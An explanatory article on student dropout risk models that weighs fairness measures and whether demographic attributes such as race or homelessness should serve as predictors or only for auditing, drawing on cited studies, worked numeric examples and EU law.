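# Demographic attributes and missing context in models that predict student risk

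## How student risk models work and how their fairness is measured

A student risk model estimates the chance that a student will fail a course, withdraw from it or drop out altogether. Schools and universities use the estimates to decide whom to contact, since they rarely have enough advisers and tutors to reach everybody. The model, the staff who read its output and the procedures they follow make up an early warning system. Early versions needed little computing. Baker, Esbenshade and colleagues (2023) describe one, the "Chicago model", in *Using Demographic Data as Predictor Variables*. An analyst combined attendance, behaviour and course grades from a pupil's first year of high school to judge whether the pupil was on track to graduate. Wisconsin's education department later ran a system that used more than 40 variables to estimate the probability that each pupil in grades 6 to 9 would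 graduate on time. It operated from 2012 to 2023, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025). The Open University, a British distance-learning university, generates more than 150,000 predictions a year, according to its *OU Analyse Dashboard* page.

Many of these models use facts about who a student is as well as what the student has done. Baker and colleagues define a demographic variable as information about the background that students bring with them to school and that the school cannot change, such as race, gender, disability or home language. Homelessness counts, because a school can work on a homeless pupil's attendance but generally cannot provide housing. English learner status is less clear, because schools cannot change the language a family speaks at home but do work to move pupils out of the official category. Some demographic attributes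 are also protected attributes, on which the law forbids discrimination. *Algorithmic Fairness in Education* (Kizilcec and Lee, 2020) lists age, sex, race, religion and disability among the protected attributes in countries such as the United States and the United Kingdom, but does not list household income. In *Should College Dropout Prediction Models Include Protected Attributes?*, Yu, Lee and Kizilcec (2021) ask whether it is fair to label a Black first-year student as at risk because Black students in earlier cohorts dropped out more often.

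### From past cohorts to an adviser's list

Suppose a student begins studying on campus in autumn 2018 at the large public US university whose records Yu and colleagues used. Nobody knows yet whether she will be back in a year. For each of the 79,182 campus students who entered in the autumns of 2012 through 2017, the university has a record of the first term and of whether the student returned the following autumn. That yes-or-no outcome is the training label.

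Yu and colleagues turned each record into 58 variables and fitted two kinds of model. Logistic regression gives every variable a weight, adds up the weighted values and converts the sum into a probability. Fitting it means finding the weights that make the probabilities best match the labels. Gradient boosted trees are a long series of small decision trees, each correcting errors left by earlier trees, so combinations of variables can affect the prediction as well as single ones. The trees did better on every metric, but by less than one percentage point.

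At the end of the new student's first term, the university runs her record through the fitted model to get her risk score, which is her estimated probability of dropping out. The university flags her if the score is above a chosen threshold. Yu and colleagues set their threshold so that the share of students above it matched the dropout rate of past cohorts, which was about one in six for campus students.

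Among the 2018 entrants, the tree model flagged 54.1% of the campus students who dropped out and 67.3% of the online students who did. It also flagged 10.9% of the campus students who returned. Returning campus students outnumber dropouts by about five to one, so at these rates roughly half of the flagged campus students came back the next autumn. Overall accuracy obscures these errors. The campus predictions were right 83.9% of the time, and Yu and colleagues put the accuracy of a rule that flags nobody at 83.1%.

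Institutions respond to risk flags in different ways. Wisconsin sorted its pupils into low, moderate and high risk, but gave schools no rules for acting on the scores and collected no systematic data on what they did. Open University tutors see a colour for each student: green for those likely to submit the next assignment, amber for those with an average chance and red for those at risk of failing or not submitting it, according to *Predictive learning analytics* by SoLAR, a learned society for the field. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) describes an adviser at a public college who starts the autumn with forty flagged students and will need a month to get through them. One is a nineteen-year-old, the first in her family to attend college, who is managing well but whose postcode, funding source and first-generation status raised her score. An international student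 who is struggling in his third language is not flagged, because most international students in past cohorts completed their studies. Both students are composites that the researchers drew from fieldwork and from patterns in the records of an Ontario college.

That college's model also depends heavily on how its training label is defined. The college counts students as successful if they complete the programme within the allowed period, and groups withdrawal, academic failure and transfer together as unsuccessful, so a student who moves to another institution gets the same label as one who ran out of money. The college has also run support programmes for years, but no record survives of who received help, so some of the students labelled successful would presumably have left without that help. Citing earlier critics, McConvey and colleagues add that the likelihood of dropping out is not a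 reliable measure of the need for help.

### The variables, and one public dataset

Student risk models use demographic attributes, study records, activity logs and information about the course, but few institutions use all four. Yu and colleagues had no activity logs, and McConvey and colleagues restricted their 46 variables to what a college knows on the day a student enrols, before there are any college grades.

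The Open University released a dataset that covers all four, and much of the research in this field relies on it. *Open University Learning Analytics dataset* (Kuzilek, Hlosta and Zdrahal, 2017) describes data from seven modules (the university's word for courses), which ran 22 times between them in 2013 and 2014. The main table has 32,593 rows. Each row is one student's registration on one run of one module, as *A Unified Survival Benchmark for Temporal Dropout Risk Prediction in Learning Analytics* (da Silva, Eicher and Longo, 2026) makes explicit, although writers often call the rows students.

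| Family | What it usually holds | In the Open University dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic attributes | Race, gender, age, disability, family income | Gender, age band, region, declared disability, deprivation band of the home area, highest earlier qualification |
| Study records | Grades, credits, course choices, attendance | Assignment scores from 0 to 100 (below 40 is a fail), submission days, earlier attempts at the module, credits under study, dates of registration and withdrawal |
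| Activity logs | Clicks, logins, page views | Number of clicks per student, per item of online material, per day: 10,655,280 rows |
| Course information | Subject, level, length, assessment | Module code, start month, length in days, dates and weights of 206 assessments, type of each of 6,364 online items |

Several features of the data affect the conclusions they can support. The deprivation band describes the student's neighbourhood, not their household. The data have no columns for race, paid work or care duties. Skipped assignments have no rows, and most final exam scores are missing. Highest earlier qualification does not fit neatly into either of the first two families.

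Researchers can define the training label from the outcome column in more than one way. According to *Utilizing grid search cross-validation with adaptive boosting for augmenting performance*, 31% of registrations ended in withdrawal, 22% in failure, 38% in a pass and 9% in a distinction. If researchers count both withdrawal and failure, the label applies to 53% of registrations. Da Silva and colleagues count only withdrawals with a valid date and get 22.7%.

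Kuzilek and colleagues also selected modules with a significant number of failing students, so the failure rates may not be typical of the university. To protect identities, they applied k-anonymity with k set to 5, which requires at least five records to share any combination of gender, age band, region, deprivation band, education and disability. Software deleted records that stood out, reducing the total by about 15%, from 38,239 to 32,593. Students with unusual combinations of attributes were the most likely to be deleted, and fairness checks by group already had the fewest cases for these students.

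### Missed students and false alarms

A threshold for flagging students produces two kinds of error. A missed student fails or leaves without being flagged, and a false alarm is a flagged student who would have succeeded. The terms "false negative" and "false positive" can be confusing because their meanings depend on which outcome the researcher calls positive. McConvey and colleagues' model predicts success, so their "false positive" is a struggling student who is not flagged. In most papers on dropout, it is a student who was flagged but would have succeeded.

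The two errors also have different consequences. A missed student gets no help, while a false alarm takes up an adviser's time and may harm the student. Instructors can lower their expectations of flagged students and, as Kizilcec and Lee point out, treat them in ways that depress their performance. Lowering the threshold reduces the number of missed students but increases false alarms.

### Three measures of fairness and why they conflict

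Researchers judge the fairness of a model by comparing its results across groups. Three comparisons recur.

- Demographic parity holds when the model flags the same share of every group.
- Equal missed-student rates hold when, among the students who do fail or leave, the same share in every group went without a flag.
- Calibration holds when a score means what it appears to mean in every group: of the students with a risk score of 30%, about 30% fail or leave.

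A flag meets the equivalent of calibration if the same share of flagged students fails in each group. An invented example shows how these demands can conflict. Groups A and B have 100 students each, and 20 students in A and 40 in B will fail. Two models score them.

| | Model 1, group A | Model 1, group B | Model 2, group A | Model 2, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who fail | 20 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
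| Flagged students | 20 | 60 | 40 | 40 |
| Flagged students who fail | 12 | 36 | 15 | 30 |
| Missed students | 8 | 4 | 5 | 10 |
| False alarms | 8 | 24 | 25 | 10 |
| Missed, as share of those who fail | 40% | 10% | 25% | 25% |
| Share of flagged students who fail | 60% | 60% | 37.5% | 75% |

Under Model 1, a flagged student has a 60% chance of failing in either group, but the model flags three times as many students in B as in A and misses four times as large a share of the failing students in A as in B. Model 2 flags 40 students in each group and misses a quarter of the failing students in each, but a flagged student has a 37.5% chance of failing in A and a 75% chance in B. Better data or a better algorithm would not remove this conflict. Write *p* for a group's failure rate, *f* for the share of the group that the model flags and *m* for the share of failing students that it misses. The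 share of flagged students who fail is then *p*(1 − *m*)/*f*. If *f* and *m* are the same in both groups and *p* is twice as high in B, this share must also be twice as high in B, unless the model misses every failing student.

This argument concerns the flags, and the scores behind them could still be calibrated. If Model 2 reported risks of 37.5% and 75% for its flagged students, and the true, lower risks for everyone else, each number would be accurate and a single threshold of 30% would produce the flags in the table. The model would then satisfy all three measures, with calibration applied only to the scores. An adviser who saw only the flags would still be misled about how the two groups compare.

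*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a stricter result for scores. It considers three conditions: scores are calibrated in each group, students who fail have the same average score in both groups, and students who succeed do too. The paper's own examples come from courts, advertising and medicine. All three conditions can hold only if the groups fail at equal rates or prediction is perfect, and they can nearly hold only if one of those is nearly true. The calibrated version of Model 2 doesn't meet the condition for failing students, whose average score is about 30% in A and 60% in B. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), a study of scores for reoffending, proves a similar result for flags. If flagged students fail at the same rate in two groups whose overall failure rates differ, then the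 groups must have different missed-student rates or different false-alarm rates, and in Model 1 both differ.

An institution therefore has to choose, and none of the measures is safe on its own. Demographic parity ignores who actually fails, but *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) notes that it can be used where no true outcomes are available, so a university could check it on the day the flags go out. Equal error rates usually require a separate threshold for each group, as Kizilcec and Lee observe, so two students with the same score may be treated differently. They argue against relying on equal meaning alone with the example of a system for men who drop out at a rate of 25% and women who drop out at 50%. If the system flags every man and a few badly chosen women, a quarter of the flagged students in each group drop out, yet nearly all the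 women who need help go without it. Where a flag brings little more than an offer of help, the missed-student rate seems to matter most. If it also brings stigma, false alarms matter more.

### Two uses of a demographic attribute

Each of these comparisons requires knowing which group a student belongs to. Demographic attributes can serve as labels for checking results by group, as here, or as predictors from which the model computes the score. An institution can train an aware model, which includes the attributes among its variables, or a blind model, which leaves them out, and check either by group afterwards. Yu and colleagues compared the two kinds of model by removing gender, first-generation status, minority status and high financial need from their 58 variables and retraining on the remaining 54. A blind model can still treat groups differently, since other variables, such as a postcode,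 carry some of the same information.

Commercial risk models in American schools differ in how they use demographic data. Baker and colleagues report that the model in PowerSchool, a widely used student records system, takes demographic data as predictors, while BrightBytes and Infinite Campus use such data only for validation. Baker and colleagues also mention an intermediate approach, in which developers give errors on some groups more weight during training so that errors are spread evenly across groups.

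An attribute can affect students' risk scores even when the data on it are too incomplete to check the model's results for the group it describes. The Ontario model included first-generation status as a predictor, but the college had that information for only 47% of students, and McConvey and colleagues judged it too incomplete to compare groups.

Yu and colleagues favour including demographic attributes as predictors, mainly because they think a model should capture the structural inequalities that expose some groups to harsher conditions. Baker and colleagues would use the attributes to check the model but not to make predictions, because they see a risk of reinforcing bias and of producing scores that staff can do little about. A third view gives priority to the circumstances that institutions do not record. Yu and colleagues give this view some support by suggesting that the scores of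 students who dropped out may vary widely because of contextual factors that current practice overlooks.

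## The case for using demographic attributes as predictors

Two students with identical records can be in quite different situations, but a blind model has to give them the same score. Kizilcec and Lee describe blindness as an attempt at fairness between individuals, because students who match on every variable the model uses get the same prediction. Computer scientists call this "fairness through unawareness", and people who favour aware models call for "fairness through awareness" instead.

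### Similar students, similar chances

*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) considers decisions such as credit offers and university admission. It proposes that people who are similar for the purposes of a decision should have similar chances of each outcome.

Dwork and colleagues assume a distance *d*(*x*, *y*) that measures how different two people are for the task, from 0 for no relevant difference to 1 for a complete one. A decision rule *M* gives each person a probability of each outcome. The rule is fair if *D*(*M*(*x*), *M*(*y*)) ≤ *d*(*x*, *y*) for every pair of people, where *D* is the gap between their probabilities. A student is either flagged or not, so *D* is the difference between two students' chances of being flagged. If the students are 0.1 apart, their chances may differ by at most ten percentage points. An ordinary risk threshold breaks this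 condition. At a threshold of 30%, a student with a risk of 31% is always flagged and a student with a risk of 29% never is, however alike they are. Dwork and colleagues allow randomised decisions, so that chances can change gradually from one person to the next.

"Fairness Through Awareness" uses "awareness" to mean knowing which people are similar. A model could measure similarity without a column for race, but group membership can change which people are similar. Dwork and colleagues imagine a minority whose culture steers its most talented students into science and engineering and its less talented ones into finance, while the majority does the reverse. An organisation that looks for talent among economics students will then find the majority's best people and the minority's weaker ones. It can recruit the same share of each group and still choose the wrong members of the minority, because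 it ignored group membership.

Dwork and colleagues concede that justifying a particular distance is one of the hardest parts of their scheme. They want the distance to be public, and suggest that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation propose it. Developers of student risk models skip this step. They in effect treat two students as alike if past records suggest the same chance of dropping out, and an aware model uses race or gender wherever either changes that estimate. Yu and colleagues use "fairness through awareness" more narrowly, as a name for aware models.

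### One record with two meanings

An invented case makes the argument concrete. On an online course, 200 students never log in, 100 from group A and 100 from group B. Half of those in group A will drop out. The students in group B tend to download the materials and study offline, and only a fifth of them will drop out. A blind model has 200 identical records, 70 of which end in dropout, so it gives everyone a risk of 35%. An aware model gives group A 50% and group B 20%. At a threshold of 30%, the two models produce these flags:

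| | Blind model | Aware model |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged in group A | 100 | 100 |
| Flagged in group B | 100 | 0 |
| Flagged students who drop out | 70 | 50 |
| Missed students | 0 | 20 |
| False alarms | 130 | 50 |

The aware model spares advisers 80 needless calls, but it misses the 20 students in group B who do leave. If advisers can easily call all 200 students, the blind model does better here. The aware model is more useful when they can't. Suppose they can reach only 100. The blind model gives them no basis for choosing among the students, so they would pick at random and reach about 35 of the future dropouts. With the aware model they would reach 50. If the university raised the threshold to 40%, the blind model would flag nobody and miss all 70.

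Adding a column for group membership does not always let a model treat a missing login differently in each group. In a plain logistic regression, the column shifts the score of every member of group B, including those who log in daily, by the same amount before the score is converted to a probability. To treat missing logins differently, the developer has to give logins a separate weight in each group or use decision trees, which can split students by group and then by logins.

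The group label in this example is a proxy for the habit of downloading. A student in group B who has stopped studying altogether still gets a risk of 20%, and a student in group A who downloads everything gets 50%. If the platform recorded downloads, and downloading explained the whole difference between the groups, the model could use them directly and the label would add nothing. The argument for using the label is therefore strongest where the institution cannot observe what makes similar records mean different things.

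### College grades and a simulated admissions office

The best-known argument for this view is in *Algorithmic Fairness* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2018), which holds that a preference for fairness should change how people use a prediction but not the prediction itself. Suppose one admissions office cares only about future grades, and another also wants more Black students in its class. The first admits the applicants with the highest predicted grades. The second may set a lower cut-off for Black applicants, but it still wants the applicants with the highest predicted grades within each group. Both offices need the most accurate ranking they can get, so if race improves the ranking, both should let the model use it.

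*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2019), which three of the four researchers wrote with the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, describes the test in detail. The researchers used a US government survey that followed a national sample of teenagers from eighth grade in 1988 until 2000, when they were in their mid-twenties. From this survey they selected 4,274 white and 469 Black students who had attended a four-year college. The predictors included high school grades and scores on tests in four subjects. The predicted outcome was a college grade average below 2.75 on the four-point American scale, which 17.8% of the white students and 30.5% of the Black students had.

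The researchers then compared three algorithms. One had no information about race, another adjusted the high school variables so that their averages were the same for Black and white students, and the third used race. For each algorithm, they ranked Black and white applicants separately and calculated how many Black students a college could admit for a given share of admitted students with low grades. When they held that share at 14%, the admitted class was 7% Black with the race-blind algorithm, 11% with the adjusted data and 19% with the race-aware algorithm. Black students made up about 10% of the sample.

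The race-aware algorithm's gain came from ranking students more accurately. The race-blind algorithm placed some Black students in the second-riskiest of ten bands, while the race-aware algorithm correctly placed them in the safest. The researchers found that high school results predicted college grades differently for Black and white students, but an algorithm without race had to apply the same relationship to both. Kizilcec likewise says, in an interview for *Testing AI fairness in predicting college dropout rate* (Fleischman, 2021), that an academic record may affect a student's chance of staying in college by different amounts in different groups.

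The size of the effect is uncertain. The admissions were simulated, and everyone in the sample had already got into a four-year college, so the data cannot show how rejected applicants would have done. The estimates for Black students come from only 469 people, who went to college in the 1990s. The model also had few other variables. Baker and colleagues suggest that this may partly explain why the gain was large here, while Yu and colleagues, who had much more information about each student, found the aware and blind models equally accurate.

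The two uses also differ in purpose, because an admissions office allocates places and an early warning system allocates help. A Black applicant whom the blind algorithm wrongly rated as high risk gains a place when the college switches to the aware one. In an early warning system, the same correction would remove that student's flag, which is a loss if the flag would have brought tutoring and a gain if it would have brought lower expectations. Yu and colleagues saw a slight shift of this kind in their risk rankings. The finding about accuracy does carry over. A more accurate ranking directs advisers' limited time to students who are more likely to leave, but it does not guarantee more help for the groups that supporters of awareness want to benefit.

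### Correcting for other people's bias

Race can also help a model discount biased information. *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* gives the example of a college that asks for teachers' recommendations. If some teachers write weaker letters for Black students, those students will earn better college grades than their letters suggest. A model needs race as an input to detect this pattern and raise its predictions for them, because it otherwise can't distinguish the students whose letters are too harsh.

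In a more extreme example from the same paper, managers rate salesmen fairly but give every saleswoman the lowest possible rating. A blind model learns that ratings predict sales, because they do for the men, who are half the staff, so it underestimates the women. An aware model learns to ignore the ratings for women and keep using them for men.

Both corrections depend on an unbiased outcome. College grades can expose unfair letters only if college teachers grade fairly. If the outcome is a biased judgement, such as a mark from a teacher who favours one group, the aware model learns that bias as though it were a fact about the students. The argument therefore applies better to predicting whether a student returns next autumn than to predicting a course grade that an instructor awards, although returning can also depend on how a university treats its students.

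### Colour-blindness

Yu and colleagues recommend including the attributes even though their own experiment did not show that doing so improves accuracy. They want models to capture structural inequalities, and they say that deliberately excluding protected attributes "can be construed as" adopting a colour-blind ideology, which critics call racist because it keeps existing inequalities in place. Kizilcec, the study's senior author, told Fleischman, more modestly, that including the attributes "at the very least acknowledges the existence of educational inequities".

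Baker and colleagues found the charge that a model without demographic attributes can hide injustice in two other papers from 2022. They reject it as a reason for using the attributes as predictors, but they explain how the injustice could be hidden. Research has found that American schools punish Black pupils more harshly than others for the same behaviour. A model without data on race would learn that pupils with many suspensions tend to drop out. A head teacher who reads its output might conclude that pupils who misbehave leave school, and blame the pupils without asking why the school suspended them. Even so, Baker and colleagues doubt that adding race would necessarily make such a model more accurate, because the suspension records already reflect the discrimination.

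Their reply turns on what staff would make of race if they saw it among the reasons for a score. They draw on the sociologist Eduardo Bonilla-Silva, who identified four habits of thought behind colour-blind racism:

- invoking equal opportunity in the abstract while ignoring how unequal opportunities are
- explaining racial patterns as natural
- blaming inequality on a group's culture
- treating racism as a problem that has mostly gone away

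Leaving race out of a model may encourage the first and last of these habits. Including it may encourage the third, because an adviser who sees "race" beside a high score may decide that the student's family does not value education, or that the risk is fixed at birth and the school cannot change it. Either conclusion draws attention away from what the school is doing. Baker and colleagues add that an institution using a model that omits race can still check the model's results by race.

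This reply answers the charge that excluding race is in itself colour-blind, but it does not show that including race does harm. Both sides are predicting how people will read a screen, and the developer controls what it shows. A model could use race but leave it off the list of reasons, although those reasons would then not fully explain the scores advisers see. An experiment could test the predictions by giving advisers the same student records with and without race among the reasons, then recording what they say caused the risk and what help they offer. Until someone runs such a test, the colour-blindness argument seems a weaker reason for using the attributes than the argument from differing meanings, which an institution can check in its own data.

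### Who has taken up the argument since 2023

Using demographic attributes as predictors was already common before the dispute intensified. In 2023, Baker and colleagues thought that favouring their use was probably the prevailing view in academic papers on predicting which students are at risk. Most researchers who held this view expected better predictions and were not making a point about colour-blindness. Newer models still use these attributes. The model in *Temporal and Between-Group Variability in College Dropout Prediction* (2024) includes gender, single-parent status and English learner status. It also calculates the share of students in a course who have the same gender, ethnicity and first-generation status as the student, so the demographic data describe the student's surroundings as well as the student.

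Outside education, *Race Aware Algorithms* (Lee, 2023), a policy paper from the Greenlining Institute, an American racial justice organisation, gives five principles and five policy recommendations for algorithms that take race into account. Lee's timetable for them depends on greater transparency about algorithms and on reliable data about race, which many institutions lack.

In June 2023 the US Supreme Court struck down the race-conscious admissions programmes at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The 19% in the simulated admissions depended on using race as a predictor and on separate lists for Black and white applicants, and American colleges can no longer lawfully rank applicants that way. The ruling did not address offers of academic support to enrolled students.

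*Algorithms Used by Universities to Predict Student Success May Be Racially Biased*, a summary of research from the American Educational Research Association, warns of what can happen without separate lists. A college that used such a model for admissions might turn away minority applicants because earlier students of the same race had been less successful. The researchers also pass on a concern that predictions could steer students into different educational tracks. Their warning is compatible with the simulation, because when one group has lower average outcomes, a race-aware model can rank its members more accurately against one another and still place most of them below a single cut-off.

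## The case for using them only to check the model

Unlike Yu and colleagues, Baker and colleagues want developers to leave demographic attributes out of the predictors and use them afterwards to compare the model's errors across groups. They find the evidence on accuracy too mixed to decide the question, so they base their argument mostly on what staff do with the scores.

### Variables that staff can act on

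Dashboards for teachers and advisers usually show both a risk score and the reasons for it. BrightBytes shows schools a pupil's absences, lateness, grades, test results and disciplinary incidents. Civitas, a system for universities, shows factors such as a falling grade average, late enrolment in courses and dropped courses. Staff can respond to each of these, for example by ringing the home of a pupil who keeps missing class. They cannot change a pupil's race, and two equally poor pupils may need quite different help if one misses school to look after a relative and the other attends but disrupts lessons.

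This argument is stronger when staff choose how to help a student based on what they see on the screen than when a flag only prompts a phone call, since an adviser who calls can ask the student what is wrong.

Baker and colleagues also argue that a demographic attribute can take weight from more useful variables. Their diagram shows homelessness lowering a pupil's chance of graduating both directly, through difficulties the school can't observe, and indirectly, because homeless pupils miss more school. Attendance is therefore a mediator, a variable through which a demographic attribute affects the outcome. A model that has both variables divides the weight between them, and it may drop attendance altogether if homelessness predicts slightly better. Baker and colleagues note that a single demographic variable supplied more than a quarter of the predictive power in some models already in use.

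A hypothetical school of 1,000 pupils shows how leaving out homelessness changes the weight a model gives to absence. The aware model uses data on which pupils are homeless, while the blind model uses only data on which pupils are often absent.

| | Pupils | Dropouts | Risk in aware model | Risk in blind model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homeless, often absent | 80 | 48 | 60% | 44% |
| Homeless, attends regularly | 20 | 8 | 40% | 11% |
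| Housed, often absent | 90 | 27 | 30% | 44% |
| Housed, attends regularly | 810 | 81 | 10% | 11% |

Frequent absence adds 33 percentage points to the risk in the blind model and 20 in the aware one, so including homelessness does reduce the weight on attendance. But if absence and homelessness are the only causes of dropout, 20 points is the true effect of absence, and a school that relied on the blind model would expect too much from improving attendance. The blind model also gives homeless pupils who attend regularly a risk of 11%, though 40% of them drop out. The diagram therefore supports a narrower claim than Baker and colleagues make. The harm arises when the two variables overlap too closely for their effects to be separated, or when the training method discards one of them. If every homeless pupil were often absent and every housed pupil attended regularly, a model could use either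 variable equally well, but staff could act only on attendance.

The argument about fixed attributes seems stronger. Suppose the school gets a homeless pupil back into class. Her predicted risk falls from 44% to 11% in the blind model, but only from 60% to 40% in the aware model, which still flags her at a threshold of 25%. The flag is right if the other effects of homelessness persist. If the school has also dealt with those, by arranging transport, meals and a place to study, her score is too high and will stay too high, because the model's data don't include that help. Baker and colleagues call this "a form of demographic destiny". Retraining on later cohorts would reduce the weight on homelessness, but if the model predicts graduation, their outcomes won't be known for years.

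Baker and colleagues think that knowing about group differences still helps schools design programmes for a whole group, as computing departments have done for women. They would look for these differences with statistical models built to describe groups, and keep the differences out of individual students' scores.

### Crude categories

Using a demographic attribute as a predictor assumes that people who share a label have something relevant in common. In Seattle, nearly 40% of the pupils recorded as Black or African American speak a language other than English at home, so one label covers children of recent immigrants and children whose families have been in the country for centuries. The British category "Asian" covers people of Chinese, Indian and Pakistani descent. A model that relies heavily on such a label pulls its members' scores towards the group average, which makes predictions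 less accurate for members who differ from that average. This can hurt students from advantaged groups too. A wealthy white student who is failing classes and often absent may get a low risk score and therefore receive no help.

Using demographic categories as predictors can also make a model less accurate for small groups. Baker and colleagues imagine a district that punishes African American, Native American and Indigenous Canadian pupils too readily for minor offences. It has enough African American pupils for the model to use that category, but too few pupils in the other two groups for it to use theirs. The model may then stop using disciplinary records, because the African American category already carries much of the same information. It becomes slightly more accurate for African American pupils but loses the variable that would have helped it identify pupils at risk in the smaller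 groups.

Crude categories can still cause problems in checks by group, although Baker and colleagues hold that such checks avoid all of these risks. A check on "Asian" students averages over the same mixture and can hide a high missed-student rate in one part of it. A crude category does less harm in a check, though, because it doesn't change anyone's score.

### When the training label is biased

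A training label can reflect unfairness as well as performance. Sometimes a student's unfair circumstances make her more likely to leave than classmates with the same school record. In other cases, a biased decision by someone at the institution becomes the label.

Baker and colleagues illustrate the second kind with a paper that Wolff and colleagues presented at a learning analytics conference in 2013. The paper reported that a model predicted course grades better when it included an unnamed demographic variable. According to Baker and colleagues, Wolff and colleagues disclosed in the question period that the variable was race. Among students with identical assignment marks and participation, those from a historically disadvantaged racial group had received lower course grades. Wolff and colleagues took this as a reason to use race as a predictor, while Baker and colleagues concluded that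 instructors had given some students worse grades than they had earned and that the model had learned to predict those lower grades.

The story comes from a conference exchange, and biased marking is only one possible explanation. Course grades often depend on a final exam and coursework, and students with equal coursework may have had unequal time to prepare for the exam. If exam preparation explains the gap, using race in the model would direct tutoring to students who could benefit. If biased marking explains it, the tutoring would go to students whose work was already good enough, and the warning might confirm the instructor's low opinion of them. An institution could test for biased marking by having somebody mark the exams without seeing names. Baker and colleagues would look for the bias with a statistical analysis of the grades and then deal with the instructors or the system, since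 changing the students' scores leaves the cause in place.

Checking the model by group does not correct for bias in the records. Suppose groups A and B have 100 students each, 20 students in each group do failing work, and biased instructors also fail 10 students in B who deserved to pass. The records now show 20 failures in A and 30 in B. A model that has learned the instructors' bias could flag exactly those 50 students and show no missed students in either group. A model that identified failing work perfectly would flag 20 in each group, but this fairer model would look worse because the 10 students wrongly failed in B would count as missed, a third of that group's recorded failures.

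Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, avoided this problem by creating the bias themselves. In seven datasets on subjects such as income, credit and medical images, they changed a chosen share of the disadvantaged group's good outcomes to bad ones in the training data and left the test data unchanged. Biased labels combined with proxies (variables that carry information about the attribute) contributed more to unequal results than a shortage of training examples from the group. A university has no untouched outcomes to test against, so it has to examine how its labels arise before it can trust a check.

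### Checks by group and constraints in training

A check by group, or "fairness audit", should use past students whom the model did not see in training. According to Baker and colleagues, the results can be used to show that a model lacks certain biases and to identify what developers need to repair. Since 2021, Digital Promise, an American education non-profit, has offered a certificate for products designed with racial equity in mind.

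Checking a model can find a problem but does not fix it. A middle course between using the attributes to predict and using them only to check is to use them as constraints in training. The developer weights each student's error, and the algorithm minimises Σ *w*ᵢ*ℓ*ᵢ, where *ℓ*ᵢ is the error on student *i* and *w*ᵢ depends on that student's group and outcome. If the model misses too many failing students in one group, the developer raises the weight on those students and trains it again. The developer needs the attributes during training, but the finished model can score new students without them.

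In the earlier invented case of 200 students who never log in, the blind model gave all of them a risk of 35%. If a constraint doubles the weight on the 50 dropouts in group A, that figure rises to 48%, because the algorithm now treats the records as 120 dropouts out of 250 students. At a threshold of 40%, the university goes from flagging nobody to flagging everybody. It reaches all 70 future dropouts, but it also raises 130 false alarms, and the score overstates the risk. Students in A and B still have identical records, so the constraint can only change how readily the model flags all of them.

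Baker and colleagues think constraints are promising but little studied. They warn that forcing the model to flag every group at the same rate could mislead staff about how serious a problem is for one of the groups. They are less worried about constraints on error rates.

### Checking without recorded demographics

Both the check and the constraint require the institution to know who belongs to which group. The data that critics want to keep out of the predictors must still exist, with the same risks of leaks and misuse, but often they do not. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, a survey of the technical work, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) point out that most methods for reducing bias assume complete demographic records, while privacy law restricts their collection and many people prefer not to disclose this information. The Ontario college's incomplete records of first-generation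 status are an ordinary example.

When race is not recorded, US lending regulators and health researchers have long estimated it from surnames and addresses. The usual method starts with the probability that someone with surname *s* belongs to racial group *r* and multiplies it by the share of that group's population living in area *g*, so P(*r* | *s*, *g*) is proportional to P(*r* | *s*) × P(*g* | *r*). A later version also uses first names.

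Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, tested how such guesses affect a measured gap. They used the later version of the method to guess the race of 1.85 million voters in North Carolina, where the voter file records self-reported race. The method labelled 140,072 of the 433,825 Black voters as white, and 74% of the voters it labelled Black had reported being Black.

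These errors mix the groups, which usually makes a gap look smaller. Suppose a student risk model misses 40% of the failing students in a minority group and 20% in the majority. If the labels are correct for 74% of the students labelled as minority and 86% of those labelled as majority, the measured miss rates would be about 35% and 23%, a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

The errors can also widen a gap, because they depend on where people live. People in mostly Black areas are more likely to be labelled Black whatever their race, and the outcome may differ in those areas too. Xin and colleagues matched the voters with average car insurance prices by postcode, age and gender. By self-reported race, Black voters faced prices $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Mixing alone would have cut the gap to $1.71, but the gap by guessed race was $3.42. For Asian voters, the gap shrank from $2.04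 to $1.77. Prices in these data vary only with postcode, age and gender, so errors that vary by postcode had an unusually large influence. The size of the distortion in student records is unknown, but Xin and colleagues argue that mixing occurs wherever an audit replaces real categories with guessed ones. Using guessed race in an audit could therefore make an unfair model look fair, or a fair one look unfair. Xin and colleagues recommend treating such an audit as a diagnostic tool, and suggest that trusted third parties could hold the real data and run the comparison.

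### Sensitive data in EU law

European law makes a distinction much like Baker and colleagues'. Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include racial or ethnic origin, religious belief and health, which generally covers disability. They do not include gender, age, family income or first-generation status. A university can therefore compare missed-student rates by gender or income under the ordinary data protection rules, but needs an exception to compare them by ethnicity.

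The EU's AI Act of 2024 adds duties for "high-risk" systems. Its Annex III lists four uses in education:

- deciding admission or assigning people to institutions
- evaluating learning outcomes, including to steer a student's learning
- assessing the level of education a person should receive
- detecting cheating in tests

The list does not name dropout prediction. It probably covers a model whose scores steer students' learning or decide who enters a programme, but it is less clear whether it covers one that only prompts a phone call.

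In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the act. It postponed the duties for systems on the list of uses to 2 December 2027 but did not change the list. Systems already in service by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

The amendment also created Article 4a, on sensitive data for detecting and correcting bias. Previously only providers of high-risk systems, roughly their developers, had this permission. It now extends to providers of other AI systems and to deployers, the organisations that use a system, so a university that buys a student risk model may check it for itself. The organisation must meet six conditions:

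- no other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job effectively
- technical limits prevent re-use, and strong security protects the data, including pseudonymisation
- only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it
- no other party receives the data or gains access to them
- the organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first
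- its records explain why using the data was strictly necessary

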